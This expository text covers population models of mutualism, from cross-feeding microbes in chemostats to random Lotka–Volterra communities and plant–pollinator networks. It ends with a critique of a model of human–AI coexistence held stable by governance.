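Vet, Gelens and Gonze (2020), in *Mutualistic cross-feeding in microbial systems generates bistability via an Allee effect*, modelled such a pair in a chemostat, a stirred vessel where fresh medium flows in and the mixture, including cells, flows out at the same steady rate. They gave each strain its own substrate to simplify the algebra, and found that a shared substrate leads to similar behaviour. The version below uses a shared sugar and the simplest possible growth rates.

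Let S be the concentration of sugar, A1 that of the amino acid that strain 1 needs, and A2 that of the one strain 2 needs. A strain must have both sugar and its amino acid to grow, so the per-capita growth rates before outflow are G1 = SA1 and G2 = SA2. The medium flows in at rate D with sugar at concentration C and no amino acids. In suitable units, each unit of growth uses one unit of sugar and one of amino acid:

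dN1/dt = N1(G1 − D)

dN2/dt = N2(G2 − D)

dS/dt = D(C − S) − G1N1 − G2N2

dA1/dt = −DA1 − G1N1 + α12G2N2

The equation for A2 mirrors the last one. The coefficient α12 is the amount of strain 1's amino acid that strain 2 releases per unit of growth. It has the same meaning as in Gause and Witt's notation.

Nothing in these equations levels off, and they contain no carrying capacity or self-limitation. But if the first three are added together, the growth terms cancel:

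d(S + N1 + N2)/dt = D(C − (S + N1 + N2))

The sum S + N1 + N2 is all the sugar in the vessel, whether dissolved or turned into cells, and it approaches C. Since S can't be negative, the two populations together can't stay above C.

The amino acids give a second condition for persistence. By the same method, A1 + N1 − α12N2 approaches zero, so in the long run N1 can't exceed α12N2. Likewise, N2 can't exceed α21N1. The strains can therefore persist only if α12α21 is above 1.

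This product is the gain of the feedback loop. In the linear model, two obligate partners with a gain above one grow without limit once they pass a threshold. In the model with sugar, they need a gain above one just to survive, and the limited sugar supply stops their growth. Vet and colleagues point out that a model without the sugar would violate conservation of mass, because the strains would make more amino acid than they consume with no material to make it from.

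Once the totals have settled, S = C − N1 − N2 and A1 = α12N2 − N1, which leaves

dN1/dt = N1((C − N1 − N2)(α12N2 − N1) − D)

Self-limitation has appeared without anyone assuming it. Each additional cell of strain 1 leaves less sugar and less amino acid for the others.

With C = 1, D = 0.1 and α = 2 for both strains, two equal populations stop growing where (1 − 2N)N = 0.1, which gives a threshold at 0.138 and a stable equilibrium at 0.362. Raising α to 6 lifts the equilibrium to 0.479, and raising α to 1,000 lifts it only to 0.4999. No value of α can lift it above 0.5, because at that point each strain has half the sugar. Doubling the sugar in the inflow with α at 2 lifts the equilibrium to 0.947.

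A fast enough flow washes out both strains, and slowing it again may not save them. In a simulation by Vet and colleagues, the populations collapsed when the dilution rate reached 0.24. They kept falling when the rate went back to 0.16, and recovered only at 0.08. The inflow in that simulation contained a little of each amino acid. Without amino acids in the inflow, as in the equations above, very rare strains die out at any dilution rate.

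Real growth rates level off when nutrients are plentiful. When Vet and colleagues included this in the model, they found the same possible outcomes, although in one comparison collapse came at about half the dilution rate that the simple version predicts. The two populations together are still limited to C, because the growth terms cancel whatever their form. The model also assumes, more doubtfully, that releasing extra amino acid places no burden on a strain. Massing, Gross and Yeakel found in *Generalized dynamics of cross-feeding bacteria* that stability depends strongly on the burden of production and on the balance between uptake and production.

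### Yeast that trade amino acids

Hoek, Axelrod and colleagues (2016), in *Resource Availability Modulates the Cooperative and Competitive Nature*, tested two strains of baker's yeast that feed each other. One could not make tryptophan but overproduced leucine, and the other could not make leucine but overproduced tryptophan. The team grew them together in 0.2-millilitre wells and moved a tenth of each culture into fresh medium every day, so a strain had to double 3.3 times a day to maintain its numbers.

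Alone, the first strain needed at least 2 micromoles of tryptophan per litre to survive this dilution, and the second needed at least 32 micromoles of leucine. The team then grew the strains together at 16 doses of the two amino acids, always with eight times as much leucine as tryptophan. At each dose, they started cultures with six ratios of the two strains and grew them for seven days.

| Tryptophan and leucine added (micromoles per litre) | Outcome |
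|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | Both strains die out |
| 1 and 8 | Both survive, but only together |
| 8 and 64 | Both survive alone, and both are more abundant together |
| 32 and 256 | Both survive together, but the tryptophan-requiring strain is less abundant than it is alone |
| Highest doses, up to 200 and 1,600 | One strain displaces the other |

Where both strains survived, their densities levelled off or were approaching a plateau. For cultures that hadn't settled after seven days, the team estimated the equilibrium from the growth rates.

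The model that the team compared with these results is simpler than the chemostat equations:

dN1/dt = r1N1(1 − N1 − N2)(N2 + a) / (N2 + a + κ) − δN1

Here a is the dose of amino acids, κ sets how soon their benefit levels off, and δ is the loss from dilution. The model correctly predicted the order of the outcomes from low doses to high, but it was wrong about which strain would be more abundant alone at high doses. Hoek and colleagues assumed the factor 1 − N1 − N2, but the sugar count gives a reason for it, because C − N1 − N2 is the sugar that the cells haven't used.

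Earlier models disagreed about whether a pair recovers more slowly as it nears a limit. The yeast recovered more slowly near extinction. The team started cultures at 48 combinations of total density and ratio. At the dose of 1 and 8, the strains soon reached a ratio of one to one, but their total changed slowly. It rose to the equilibrium if they had started with enough cells and fell to zero if they had started with too few cells or too unequal a ratio. At 32 and 256, the total settled quickly, while the ratio was still changing after five days. An observer could therefore tell which kind of collapse was closer by whether the total or the ratio changed more slowly, without growing either strain alone.

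The two strains are almost genetically identical, so they compete for everything except the two amino acids. Hoek and colleagues expect partners with more distinct needs to remain mutualists over a wider range of conditions, and this happens in their model.

### Partners that take turns

A finite food supply keeps populations finite, but it doesn't ensure that they reach steady sizes. Yurtsev, Conwill and Gore (2016), in *Oscillatory dynamics in a bacterial cross-protection mutualism*, grew two strains of *E. coli* that protect rather than feed each other. One breaks down the antibiotic ampicillin and the other breaks down chloramphenicol, so together they survive doses of the two drugs that stop either strain alone. With daily dilution, the ratio between the strains varied by nearly four orders of magnitude over a three-day cycle. At higher doses, the swings threatened the populations' survival,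 and the populations eventually collapsed.

In *Migration alters oscillatory dynamics and promotes survival in connected bacterial populations*, Gokhale, Conwill and colleagues (2018) used the same strains and diluted them a hundredfold each day. With 10 micrograms of ampicillin and 8 micrograms of chloramphenicol per millilitre, the cycles continued for the full 15 days. With 20 micrograms of chloramphenicol per millilitre, every culture died within seven days.

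The model by Gokhale and colleagues tracks the two strains and the two drugs. When ampicillin-resistant cells are common at the start of a day, they clear the ampicillin quickly and the other strain multiplies. The few chloramphenicol-resistant cells take longer to clear the chloramphenicol, which slows the common strain's growth, so the rarer strain's share rises. The benefit to each strain is limited because its partner can at most remove all of the drug. Total density is limited only because the model assumes a joint carrying capacity.

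In the model, a culture on its own dies out at 16 micrograms of chloramphenicol. Gokhale and colleagues exchanged cells between pairs of cultures at this dose and found that moderate exchange gave the cultures the best chance of lasting ten days. In the simulations, the best rate was about 5% of the cells per day. Too much exchange makes the two cultures rise and fall together, so both can reach their low point on the same day.

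Cross-feeding can also cause cycles. In *Metabolic interplay drives population cycles in a cross-feeding microbial community*, Ross, Im and colleagues (2025) paired an *E. coli* strain that can't make tyrosine with one that can't make phenylalanine. With no added amino acids, or with moderate amounts, the two strains settled at an equilibrium over ten days of daily dilution. With small amounts, each strain was abundant every second day, alternating with the other.

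The chemostat equations above can't explain this, because in them a strain releases amino acid whenever it grows. Ross and colleagues measured what each strain released and found that the strain starved of amino acid did most of the feeding. A strain short of the amino acid it needs keeps taking up glucose, can't use all of the amino acid it makes for its partner, and leaks the surplus. The well-fed partner runs short of glucose instead and leaks almost nothing, so the first strain goes on starving. The starving strain's share of the culture shrinks until it can't supply enough for its partner, and the roles switch.

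Their model has five equations, one for each strain, one for each amino acid and one for glucose, which ultimately limits the community. They fitted it to the ten-day experiment, and it predicted the outcome at doses they hadn't used for fitting. A second model, which assumed different regulation inside the cells, also reproduced the cycles. The evidence for the feedback is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular biochemical cause.

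In the fitted model, the strains also cycle when the dilution is continuous, so the daily transfers don't cause the cycles. A simplified version shows that this kind of cycle requires the product of the two production coefficients to exceed the product of the two consumption coefficients, which is again the condition α12α21 > 1. A strong feedback loop that leads to infinite populations in the linear model can instead lead to a survival threshold or to cycles when the model includes nutrients, depending on when the strains release them.

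Mian and colleagues' proof that two self-limiting species cannot cycle doesn't rule out these fluctuations, because it covers models in which growth depends only on the two species' densities, while here it also depends on nutrients left over from earlier. Natural strains can fluctuate too. *Metabolic feedbacks drive population dynamics and can lead to oscillations* describes two leaf bacteria whose populations rise and fall in turn. *Sphingomonas* supplies carbon and vitamins to *Rhizobium*, which outgrows it, runs out of vitamins and slows down until *Sphingomonas* recovers.

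### Why more cross-feeding can look like more competition

Nutrients may explain these limits. Meacock and Mitri (2026) worked out in general what the Lotka–Volterra coefficients correspond to in a model that includes nutrients, in the EcoEvoRxiv preprint *Emergent competition resolves the paradox of stable microbial mutualisms*. Massimo Amicone joined them for a later version.

They looked at how fast the growth rate itself changes. The growth rate G1 depends on the nutrients, so it changes only when they do. Nutrients change partly because of inflow and outflow, and partly because of what the cells take up and release, which is proportional to the number of cells. The result has a familiar form:

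dG1/dt = r′1 − s′1N1 + b′12N2

At equilibrium the left side is zero, so the equation reduces to the Lotka–Volterra equilibrium condition with new coefficients. The derivation requires only a growth rate that varies smoothly with the nutrients. Earlier methods usually required the assumption that nutrients adjust much faster than populations.

The chemostat pair shows how this works. Since G1 = SA1, the product rule gives dG1/dt = A1 dS/dt + S dA1/dt. With two equal strains at equilibrium, both growing at rate D, substituting the nutrient equations gives

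r′ = DA(C − 2S)

s′ = D(A + S)

b′ = D(αS − A)

The last line contains both sides of the partnership. An extra unit of partner releases amino acid, which helps in proportion to αS, and uses up sugar, which hurts in proportion to A. When amino acid is scarce the help is larger. When it is plentiful the lost sugar matters more, and b′ is negative. With C = 1 and D = 0.1 as before:

| α | Density of each strain | r′ | −s′ | b′ |
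|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.33 | 0.010 | −0.063 | 0.033 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.016 | −0.064 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.069 | −0.100 | −0.055 |
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.220 | −0.244 | −0.215 |

As the strains release more amino acid, the coefficient for their effect on each other changes from positive to strongly negative. Both populations still grow because r′ also rises.

Meacock and colleagues found the same pattern in a more realistic model, in which growth rates level off and starving cells release some amino acids. As they raised the production of only one strain, the effects between the strains changed from positive to negative, while the terms that stand in for r changed from negative to positive. The equilibrium was stable throughout, and communities of five strains with random parameters behaved similarly.

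The result depends on each strain needing both nutrients. In a second model, where either nutrient could replace the other, more exchange reduced the overlap between the strains' needs instead of increasing it.

The strains are still mutualists, since neither can live without the other in any row of the table. The negative sign means that, close to equilibrium, a few extra partner cells would at first lower a strain's growth rate, because sugar has become the scarcer nutrient. Hoek and colleagues' yeast moved towards competition for a similar reason when the team added amino acids, but added amino acids can free one strain from its partner, and the partner may then disappear. In Meacock and colleagues' model, extra production never led one strain to exclude the other when the medium contained no amino acids.

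Meacock and colleagues also tested the method on published data from two artificial gut communities, of 15 and 12 species. For each pair of species, they calculated how far the coefficients lay from the boundary at which coexistence fails. Pairs in which one species had displaced the other were typically 13.5 times closer to that boundary than pairs that coexisted. This is good support for the underlying resource models, but it is little evidence about mutualism, because those models include only nutrient consumption, not cross-feeding. They also argue that any two-species model of this type puts excluded pairs on the boundary, so the test mostly shows that the fitted models predicted the right exclusions.

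### Whether explicit resources rescue Lotka–Volterra

Cropp and Norbury (2019) argue that accounting for resources "saves the Lotka–Volterra model". They attribute the model's trouble with mutualism to the carrying capacity, which conveniently represents the environment when species compete or eat each other but has to be negative for obligate mutualists. When each population draws on an explicit resource, they find a sensible solution in the case that corresponds to the linear model's "fail diagram" for obligate mutualists. Competition, predation and mutualism can then share one framework.

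The chemostat pair supports the first half of this argument, because including the sugar in the model was enough to replace unlimited growth with a stable equilibrium. Much of the apparent defect in the mathematics of mutualism came from leaving out a resource.

Hoek and colleagues object that the Lotka–Volterra model can't describe an obligate mutualism without "ever-expanding populations", and they count avoiding this as a success of their own model. Their objection holds when both partners are obligate. Vet and colleagues add that models with and without nutrients can behave differently, and that Lotka–Volterra equations leave out growth rates that respond nonlinearly.

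The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because neither defends a model with fixed linear benefits and no underlying resource. They mostly dispute whether the repaired model should still be called Lotka–Volterra. In the chemostat pair, eliminating the nutrients from the equations leaves a product of two factors that both contain the densities, and no choice of constants turns that product into the Lotka–Volterra form r1 − s1N1 + b12N2.

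Meacock and colleagues' mapping keeps the linear form of the Lotka–Volterra model but changes the meaning of the coefficients. They suggest that ecologists could estimate such coefficients from population growth, without measuring nutrients. But the mapping applies at an equilibrium, which the modeller usually has to find by simulating the full model first, and the coefficients can be badly misleading away from it. For example, an ordinary Lotka–Volterra model with the values for α = 6 gives the correct density of 0.48 for each strain, but it also predicts that a strain alone would reach r′/s′ = 0.90, so that removing its partner would nearly double its numbers. In the full model, a strain without its partner has no source of amino acid and washes out.

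A linear model can still summarise how a stable community responds to small disturbances. The case for abandoning it is stronger for questions about losing a partner, crossing a survival threshold or changing the food supply, at least for obligate mutualists. A model that tracks nutrients explicitly needs more measurements, but it can answer those questions, and experimenters can set its limit on growth by changing the amount of sugar in the medium.

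## Communities of many mutualists

Most mutualists, unlike the senita moth, have more than one partner species. A bumblebee visits many kinds of flower, and most of those flowers attract several kinds of insect. Each extra partner adds another feedback loop, so benefits too weak to cause runaway growth between two species can cause it in a larger community.

Suppose that n species all have the same r and s, and that each gains b from every unit of every other species:

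dNi/dt = Ni(r − sNi + b × total density of the other species)

If all of them have density N, each receives a benefit of (n − 1)bN, and growth stops at

N = r / (s − (n − 1)b)

This is positive only if (n − 1)b is below s. For two species that is the familiar condition b < s. With eleven species, each has ten partners, so b must stay below a tenth of s. With r = s = 1 and b = 0.09, the densities are:

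| Number of species | Density of each |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 1.8 |
| 11 | 10 |
| 12 | 100 |
| 13 | no equilibrium |

Adding a thirteenth species makes the stable community grow without limit. If all thirteen start at 0.1, they reach infinity at time 4.84. Stability here depends on how many partners each species has, not on the total number of species, so a thousand species that each exchange benefits with only ten others would also settle at 10.

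### Why mutualism gained a reputation for instability

In 1972, May asked whether a large complex system would be stable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) describes the paper as "something of a polemic" against the view that ecosystems are intricate because this helps them to be stable. May wrote no growth equations. Instead, he assumed that the community had an equilibrium and filled in its Jacobian at random. Each diagonal entry was −1, so every population would recover from a disturbance on its own. Each other entry was zero with probability 1 − C, and otherwise came from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. When n is large, such a community is almost certainly stable if

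σ√(nC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable if the left side is above 1. More species, more connections and stronger interactions all make stability less likely.

The square root is there because random effects partly cancel. If every species affects every other with a strength of 0.1 and a random sign, the limit is about 100 species. If all the effects are positive, nothing cancels, and the limit is 10.

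Allesina and Tang (2012), in *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, worked out the limits for particular types of interaction. For mutualism, (n − 1)C times the average effect must be below the strength of self-limitation, which is the condition for identical species with the average number of partners, (n − 1)C, in place of n − 1. They also searched by simulation for the largest communities that were stable at least half the time. With C = 0.1 and σ a quarter of the self-limitation, they found:

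| Type of interaction | Largest number of species |
|---|---|
| Predator and prey | 1,201 |
| Random signs | 168 |
| Competition | 62 |
| Mutualism | 41 |
| Nested mutualism | 28 |

In a nested network, the partners of a specialist are also partners of the more generalist species. Nesting lowers the limit because it gives the generalists more help than average.

*Complex systems in Ecology* (2022) plots the eigenvalues for a community of 1,000 species and shows why mutualism is so destabilizing. Most of the eigenvalues form a compact cloud, but one lies far to the right and can make the community unstable by itself. This eigenvalue corresponds to a disturbance in which all the species increase together.

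Mutualistic communities are more stable in some models. *Exchange, Reciprocity and Stability* describes a model that tracks the resources microbes consume and exchange. If every pair exchanges resources reciprocally, the community is guaranteed to be stable, however strong the mutualism. *Disorder-promoted stability* (2026) reports that adding disorder can make a mainly mutualistic network more stable, and that this happens more often in larger and denser networks. However, a large network that disorder often makes more stable can still be less stable than a small one.

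### Stone's objection

In 2020, Lewi Stone disputed Allesina and Tang's conclusion that mutualism destabilizes communities. They had kept the diagonal entries of the Jacobian fixed while changing the type of interaction. In a Lotka–Volterra model, these entries are −sN, where s is the strength of a species' self-limitation and N is its equilibrium abundance. Mutualism raises N and so makes the entries more negative, which favors stability.

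Stone restored the species' densities to the stability analysis. He gave every species r = 1 and s = 1 and raised the share of mutualistic interactions in communities where the rest were exploitative. The slowest recovery rate increased until about 42% of interactions were mutualistic, and then stayed at 1. The rarest species tends to recover most slowly, and mutualism increases its density.

For the eleven species with b = 0.09, the Jacobian has one eigenvalue of −1, for a disturbance that hits all the species equally, and ten of −10.9. If one species loses a few individuals, about 3% of its loss remains after one time unit, compared with 37% without mutualism. But if all eleven lose the same fraction, they recover no faster than they would alone.

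The two sides differ mainly in what they hold constant. Stone fixes the growth rates, so stronger mutualism means larger populations. If one instead fixes the populations at 1, stronger mutualism requires a lower r for each species. With b = 0.09, r must be 0.1, and a disturbance that hits all eleven species equally fades ten times more slowly than it would without mutualism. Stone considers this alternative realistic for species that depend on others, but objects that it changes two things at once.

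Both approaches require (n − 1)b to stay below s. When it reaches s, the equilibrium becomes unstable under Allesina and Tang's criterion and disappears in Stone's model. Stone concedes that a large mutualistic community has an equilibrium only within a narrow range of interaction strengths. He suggests that nature may select for communities within that range as species arrive one by one. His result is good evidence that mutualists return quickly to an equilibrium if they have one, but it does little to show that an equilibrium will exist.

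### One equilibrium, many, or none

May's method starts from an equilibrium, so it can't determine where a community goes if it has none. Physicists have since studied the full Lotka–Volterra equations with random interactions:

dNi/dt = Ni(1 − Ni + Σ bijNj)

The sum runs over all the other species. Each bij has mean μ/n and standard deviation σ/√n, so μ is positive when species help each other on average. Some papers use the opposite sign. A third parameter, γ, is the correlation between the effects that two species have on each other. At γ = 1 the two effects are equal, and near γ = −1 a benefit to one species usually comes with harm to the other.

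For large n, Roy, Biroli and colleagues (2019), in *Numerical implementation of dynamical mean field theory for disordered systems*, describe three phases, or regions of parameter space with different behaviour. They illustrate them with 100 species that slightly harm each other on average (μ = −4 in the notation here) and γ = 0:

| σ | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1 | The populations reach the same equilibrium from any start |
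| 2 | The populations keep fluctuating and never settle |
| 4 | Some populations reach infinity in finite time and the others die out |

In the last row, the average effect is −0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so about 46% of the effects are helpful. Some species happen to help each other more than they limit themselves, so their populations can grow without limit even though the community's species compete on average. Roy and colleagues call this a pathology of the model and say that steeper self-limitation could cure it, as accelerating crowding did for two species.

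Variation also makes cooperative communities more fragile. With identical species, μ can be anything below 1. For a very large community with γ = 0, the equations give a lower limit of 0.69 at σ = 1, and the limit falls to zero at σ = √2. Even below the limit, about 32% of species die out at σ = 1, whatever the value of μ, because their particular mix of partners and competitors harms them too much.

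When σ exceeds √2/(1 + γ), the single equilibrium becomes unstable, and the number of equilibria grows exponentially with the number of species. An equilibrium can be stable for the species present and still let a missing species invade. In *Fragile vs robust Multiple Equilibria phases in generalized Lotka-Volterra model*, Louis-Sarrola and Ros (2026) found that every internally stable equilibrium can be invaded when γ is low. When γ is high enough, above about 0.71 at σ = 2, exponentially many equilibria are both internally stable and resistant to invasion, so which species survive can depend on the community's history.

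These boundaries are exact only for infinitely many species. Roy and colleagues find that the boundaries describe communities of more than 200 species well, but *Generating-functional analysis of random Lotka-Volterra systems* (2024) notes that individual communities can still diverge in the region labelled as having a unique equilibrium.

### What saturation changes

A saturating benefit can remove the phase of unbounded growth, but with many partners there are two ways to apply it. Each partner's help can level off separately, or the total can level off. With b = 0.09 and h = 0.1, identical species settle at these densities:

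| Number of species | Linear benefit | Each partner's help saturates | Total help saturates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 13 | no equilibrium | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| 101 | no equilibrium | 81 | 10 |

Both versions keep the populations finite, but with separate saturation every new partner species raises the limit, so populations in a community with many species can still become implausibly large. For a foraging bee, it is better to saturate the total benefit, because time spent handling one kind of flower is not available for another.

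Zenari, Ferraro and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with quenched random interactions and saturating nonlinear response*, chose separate saturation because it is easier to analyse:

dNi/dt = Ni(1 − Ni + Σ bijNj / (1 + hNj)) + λ

where λ is a tiny rate of immigration. They acknowledge a cost, which is that the result depends on how an ecologist divides organisms into species. With h = 0.1, a partner at density 10 contributes 5 times its b. If the same organisms count as two species at density 5, they contribute 6.7 times b.

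The upper limit from Wright's model also applies here. Ignoring immigration, population i can't stay above 1 plus the sum of its positive bij divided by h, so the unbounded phase disappears. The region with a single equilibrium also grows, and grows more when the effects level off sooner. This region is larger for cooperative communities than for competitive ones, the reverse of Allesina and Tang's ranking. As with two species, the feedback weakens as densities rise.

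What remains beyond that region is a phase with many possible outcomes, which Zenari and colleagues divide in two. They tested for chaos by measuring how quickly two almost identical starting points diverged, and they also ran each community twice from different starts. With μ = −3, σ = 5 and h = 0.1, the behaviour depends on γ:

| γ | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | One equilibrium |
| 0 | Chaos, with species repeatedly replacing each other |
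| 0.9 | Small fluctuations and rare switches, around a state that depends on the start |

They call the chaos transient, meaning that it may eventually die away. Sidhom and Galla (2020), in *Ecological communities from random generalised Lotka-Volterra dynamics with non-linear feedback*, saw runs that looked chaotic for a long time before they settled, so one can't always tell lasting chaos from a slow approach to equilibrium in a simulation of limited length. The immigration brings back species that have almost vanished, and Zenari and colleagues found that its rate affects their measures of chaos.

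Saturation doesn't save every species, even when the community has a single equilibrium. With μ = 0.5, σ = 1, γ = 0 and h = 0.1, solving Zenari and colleagues' equations shows that about 17% of species die out, apart from the few individuals that immigration supplies. That is about half the share in the linear model, but these species help each other on average, and saturation limits every benefit they receive.

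A limit on harm protects species more directly. Sidhom and Galla capped the total effect of the other species on each species at a, whether helpful or harmful. The cap on benefits prevents any population from staying above 1 + a. If a is below 1, the cap on harm also prevents extinction, because even the most harmful mix of neighbours leaves a rare species with a positive growth rate. Their model can still have many equilibria, or populations that never settle, if the interactions vary enough.

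Most of these problems arise only when some interactions are harmful. If every effect is positive and every species can live alone, each grows when rare, so none dies out. If the benefits also saturate, the squeezing argument used for Wright's pair works for any number of species and leads to one equilibrium. Obligate partners, however, can have a survival threshold even without harmful interactions. A real meadow has both obligate partners and harmful interactions, such as competition for light and water among plants that share pollinators.

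### Plants, pollinators and nested networks

Patil and Altieri (2026), in *The role of nestedness and saturating feedback in bipartite ecological systems*, modelled that mixture. Their community has two groups, such as plants and pollinators. Species mostly compete within a group and mostly help across groups, and only the help saturates. For each plant the equation is

dPi/dt = Pi(1 − Pi − competition from other plants + U / (1 + h|U|))

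where U is the total that its pollinators would contribute without saturation. The animals follow an equation of the same form.

Let μc and σc be the mean and variability of competition, and μm and σm those of the mutualism. If the benefits are linear, every plant is linked to every animal and the two effects within a pair are uncorrelated, the community keeps a single equilibrium only while σc² + σm² is below 2. Adding mutualism adds variability, so it makes the equilibrium easier to lose. With weak saturation the condition becomes approximately

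σc² + σm² − 4hσm²μm / (μc − μm) < 2

In one of their examples, μc = 4, μm = 2, σc = 0.5 and σm = 1.68. The first two terms add up to 3.07, so the linear model has many attractors. Raising h above about 0.095 brings the left side below 2 and restores the single equilibrium. The approximation fails when the average benefit is close to the average competition, because the last term then becomes very large.

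Simulations of fully connected communities agreed with the spread of abundances the theory predicted, and more species survived when the mutualism was stronger or saturated sooner. Patil and Altieri conclude that when benefits saturate, no amount of variation in the effects between plants and animals can cause unbounded growth. This conclusion doesn't cover effects among plants or among animals, which are still linear. These effects are drawn from a normal distribution, so some plants help other plants, and enough variation in them could make growth unbounded again.

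Ecologists have disagreed for years about whether nestedness helps mutualistic communities. Rohr, Saavedra and Bascompte (2014), in *On the structural stability of mutualistic systems*, noted that earlier studies had found no unified answer on how a network's architecture affects its persistence. The question is hard partly because nested networks usually also have a few species with very many partners and many with few, and this unevenness has its own effects.

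To separate the two, Patil and Altieri simulated population growth on real networks from the Web of Life database and on randomised versions in which species had the same numbers of partners but different links. Survival did not depend systematically on nestedness. Among the real networks that were more nested than their numbers of partners would predict, 56% had lower survival than the randomised versions. That is close enough to half to suggest that nestedness makes little difference, and it is weak evidence that nestedness lowers survival.

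Nestedness alone is a poor guide to stability. The usual index averages the share of a specialist's partners that a generalist also has, but in theory stability depends more on the total number of shared partners. A plant that shares both of its two pollinators with a generalist scores 100%, and one that shares eight of its ten scores 80%, but the second adds four times as many shared partners. Patil and Altieri tried swapping links in one nested network without changing any species' number of partners. Of the possible swaps, 48% raised both the index and the total overlap, and greater overlap makes the community less stable. Only 12.3% raised the index while lowering the overlap. A carefully arranged nested network could therefore be more stable than a random one.

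These simulations used random interaction strengths, not measured ones, which limits how well their results apply to real pollinators. In the tests on artificial networks, μm was 0.15 and σm was 0.5, so for species with an average of ten partners, about 46% of the supposedly mutualistic effects were harmful. Because h was 0.01, the benefit levelled off only at 100 times the growth rate of a species on its own. A network of consistently helpful pollinators whose benefits saturate early might respond differently to nesting.

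## A model of human–AI coexistence held stable by governance

In April 2026, Chakraborty used the mathematics of mutualism to propose a model in which people and AI systems depend on each other and governance keeps the relationship stable. People rely on AI for memory, prediction, search, coordination, automation, simulation and physical help. AI systems rely on people for data, energy, maintenance, evaluation, legal permission, social acceptance and places to operate.

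Chakraborty treats AI as another species only by structural analogy. In both cases, coexistence is more likely to last when both sides gain, neither can push all its burdens onto the other indefinitely, and the surroundings allow sanctions and exit.

The paper offers this as a replacement for obedience, the ideal behind Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. An AI system that follows every instruction can still do harm if the instructions are incomplete or people want conflicting things. Chakraborty calls the alternative "conditional mutualism under governance". Governance here includes monitoring AI systems while they run, releasing them in stages, rolling them back when necessary, and holding someone legally accountable.

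### What the model tracks

The model describes individuals instead of population sizes. Each person and AI agent has a level of physical viability, trust and social legitimacy. Each AI agent also has a level of development, which represents its freedom to grow. A model of 100 people and 25 AI agents therefore has 400 variables.

For each pair of a person and an AI agent, the model compares what each supplies with what the other needs. It scores the match in each direction from 0 to 1, then multiplies the average of the two scores by how much contact the pair has to get the pair's coupling weight, w.

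All the variables then follow one equation:

dx/dt = b − Ax − νx³

Here x is the list of all the variables, and b is the background support that each receives from outside the relationship (not the benefit strength, as in earlier sections). The last term cubes each variable separately and slows its growth more and more steeply as it rises. The matrix A combines the linear effects:

A = self-limitation + governance + conflict − mutual coupling

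Because of the minus sign in front of Ax, self-limitation and governance pull the variables back towards zero, while mutual coupling pushes them up.

Chakraborty derives the equation from a score for the whole society. The score rises with safety, mutual usefulness, reversibility and freedom to develop, and it falls with conflict. The variables always move in the direction that raises the score fastest.

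### The ecological condition again

Two variables are enough to show how the model works. Let x1 belong to a person and x2 to an AI agent, each with background support and self-limitation of 1, and leave out the cubic term for now:

dx1/dt = 1 − x1 + wx2

dx2/dt = 1 − x2 + wx1

The right-hand sides are the brackets from the shared Lotka–Volterra example, with w in place of the benefit strength. The equilibrium is again 1/(1 − w), which is positive only if w is below 1.

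The dynamics differ because only Lotka–Volterra multiplies each bracket by the population size. In this model, two equal partners with w = 1.5 follow dx/dt = 1 + 0.5x, so they grow exponentially and don't reach infinity in finite time. When w is below 1, the slowest recovery rate is 1 − w, so recovery slows as w approaches 1, as it did in the carrying-capacity model.

Chakraborty's main theorem covers any number of people and AI agents. If A is positive definite, which for a symmetric matrix means all its eigenvalues are positive, there is exactly one equilibrium, and society reaches it from any starting point. Ecologists use much the same test. In a model of pollinator communities, *Nested species interactions promote feasibility over stability* (2016) finds a single globally stable equilibrium when the eigenvalues of the interaction matrix have positive real parts. Otherwise, there may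 be alternative states or unbounded growth.

In the paper, A is guaranteed to be positive definite if the smallest eigenvalue of self-limitation, governance and conflict together exceeds the largest eigenvalue of mutual coupling. For the pair above, this means w < 1. The condition is harder to meet in a larger society. If each of n people is linked to each of m AI agents with the same weight w, the largest eigenvalue of the coupling is w√(nm). With 100 people, 25 agents and self-limitation of 1, w has to stay below 0.02.

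Governance can make up the difference. If it adds g to the self-limitation of both partners, they settle at 1/(1 + g − w). With w = 1.5, this gives:

| Governance (g) | Level of each partner |
|---|---|
| 0 | grows exponentially |
| 0.5 | grows steadily, without limit |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.4 |

With neither governance nor a partner, each side would settle at 1. Governance between 0.5 and 1.5 therefore keeps the relationship stable and leaves both sides better off than they would be alone, while stronger governance leaves them worse off. The formal model thus has its own version of over-governance, although its theorems cover only stability.

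If society governs only the AI agent, with g = 2, the person settles at 6 and the agent at about 3.3, and this equilibrium is stable. Yet the paper's condition fails, because the smallest eigenvalue of self-limitation and governance is the person's, which stays at 1 however strict the rules for AI become. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and it does not cover what may be the most natural kind of AI governance.

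Conflict enters A with the same sign as governance, so the proof that more governance widens the margin of stability also applies to more conflict. Conflict acts as a brake in the model because the variables move to increase a score that penalises it. Real conflict between people and AI systems could just as easily escalate.

### A ceiling by assumption

The cubic term prevents runaway growth even without governance. At w = 1.5 and g = 0, two equal partners settle at about 7.9 if ν = 0.01 and at about 72 if ν = 0.0001. Like the accelerating crowding that Moore and colleagues modeled in mutualists, the cubic term outgrows any linear benefit.

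The ceiling on every variable keeps growth finite, while governance affects where the partners settle and whether more than one outcome is possible. Trust is a good example because it can be negative. With w = 1.5, ν = 0.01 and no governance, a pair whose trust starts above about −2.2 ends at 7.9, while a pair that starts lower ends at −5.7, where each side's distrust sustains the other's. Adding governance with g = 1 removes the negative outcome.

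Ecologists commonly assume ceilings too, as Patil and Altieri note, but they can get a rough idea of the ceiling from handling time or a count of pollen grains. Chakraborty has no measurement that would set ν.

Other models of people and AI have similar problems. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) puts a ceiling on machine capability, part of which doesn't depend on human abilities, and says that the studies it cites provide no empirical estimate of that part. In *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026), human cognition, data quality and model capability can reinforce one another so strongly that they reach no finite equilibrium within the period studied.

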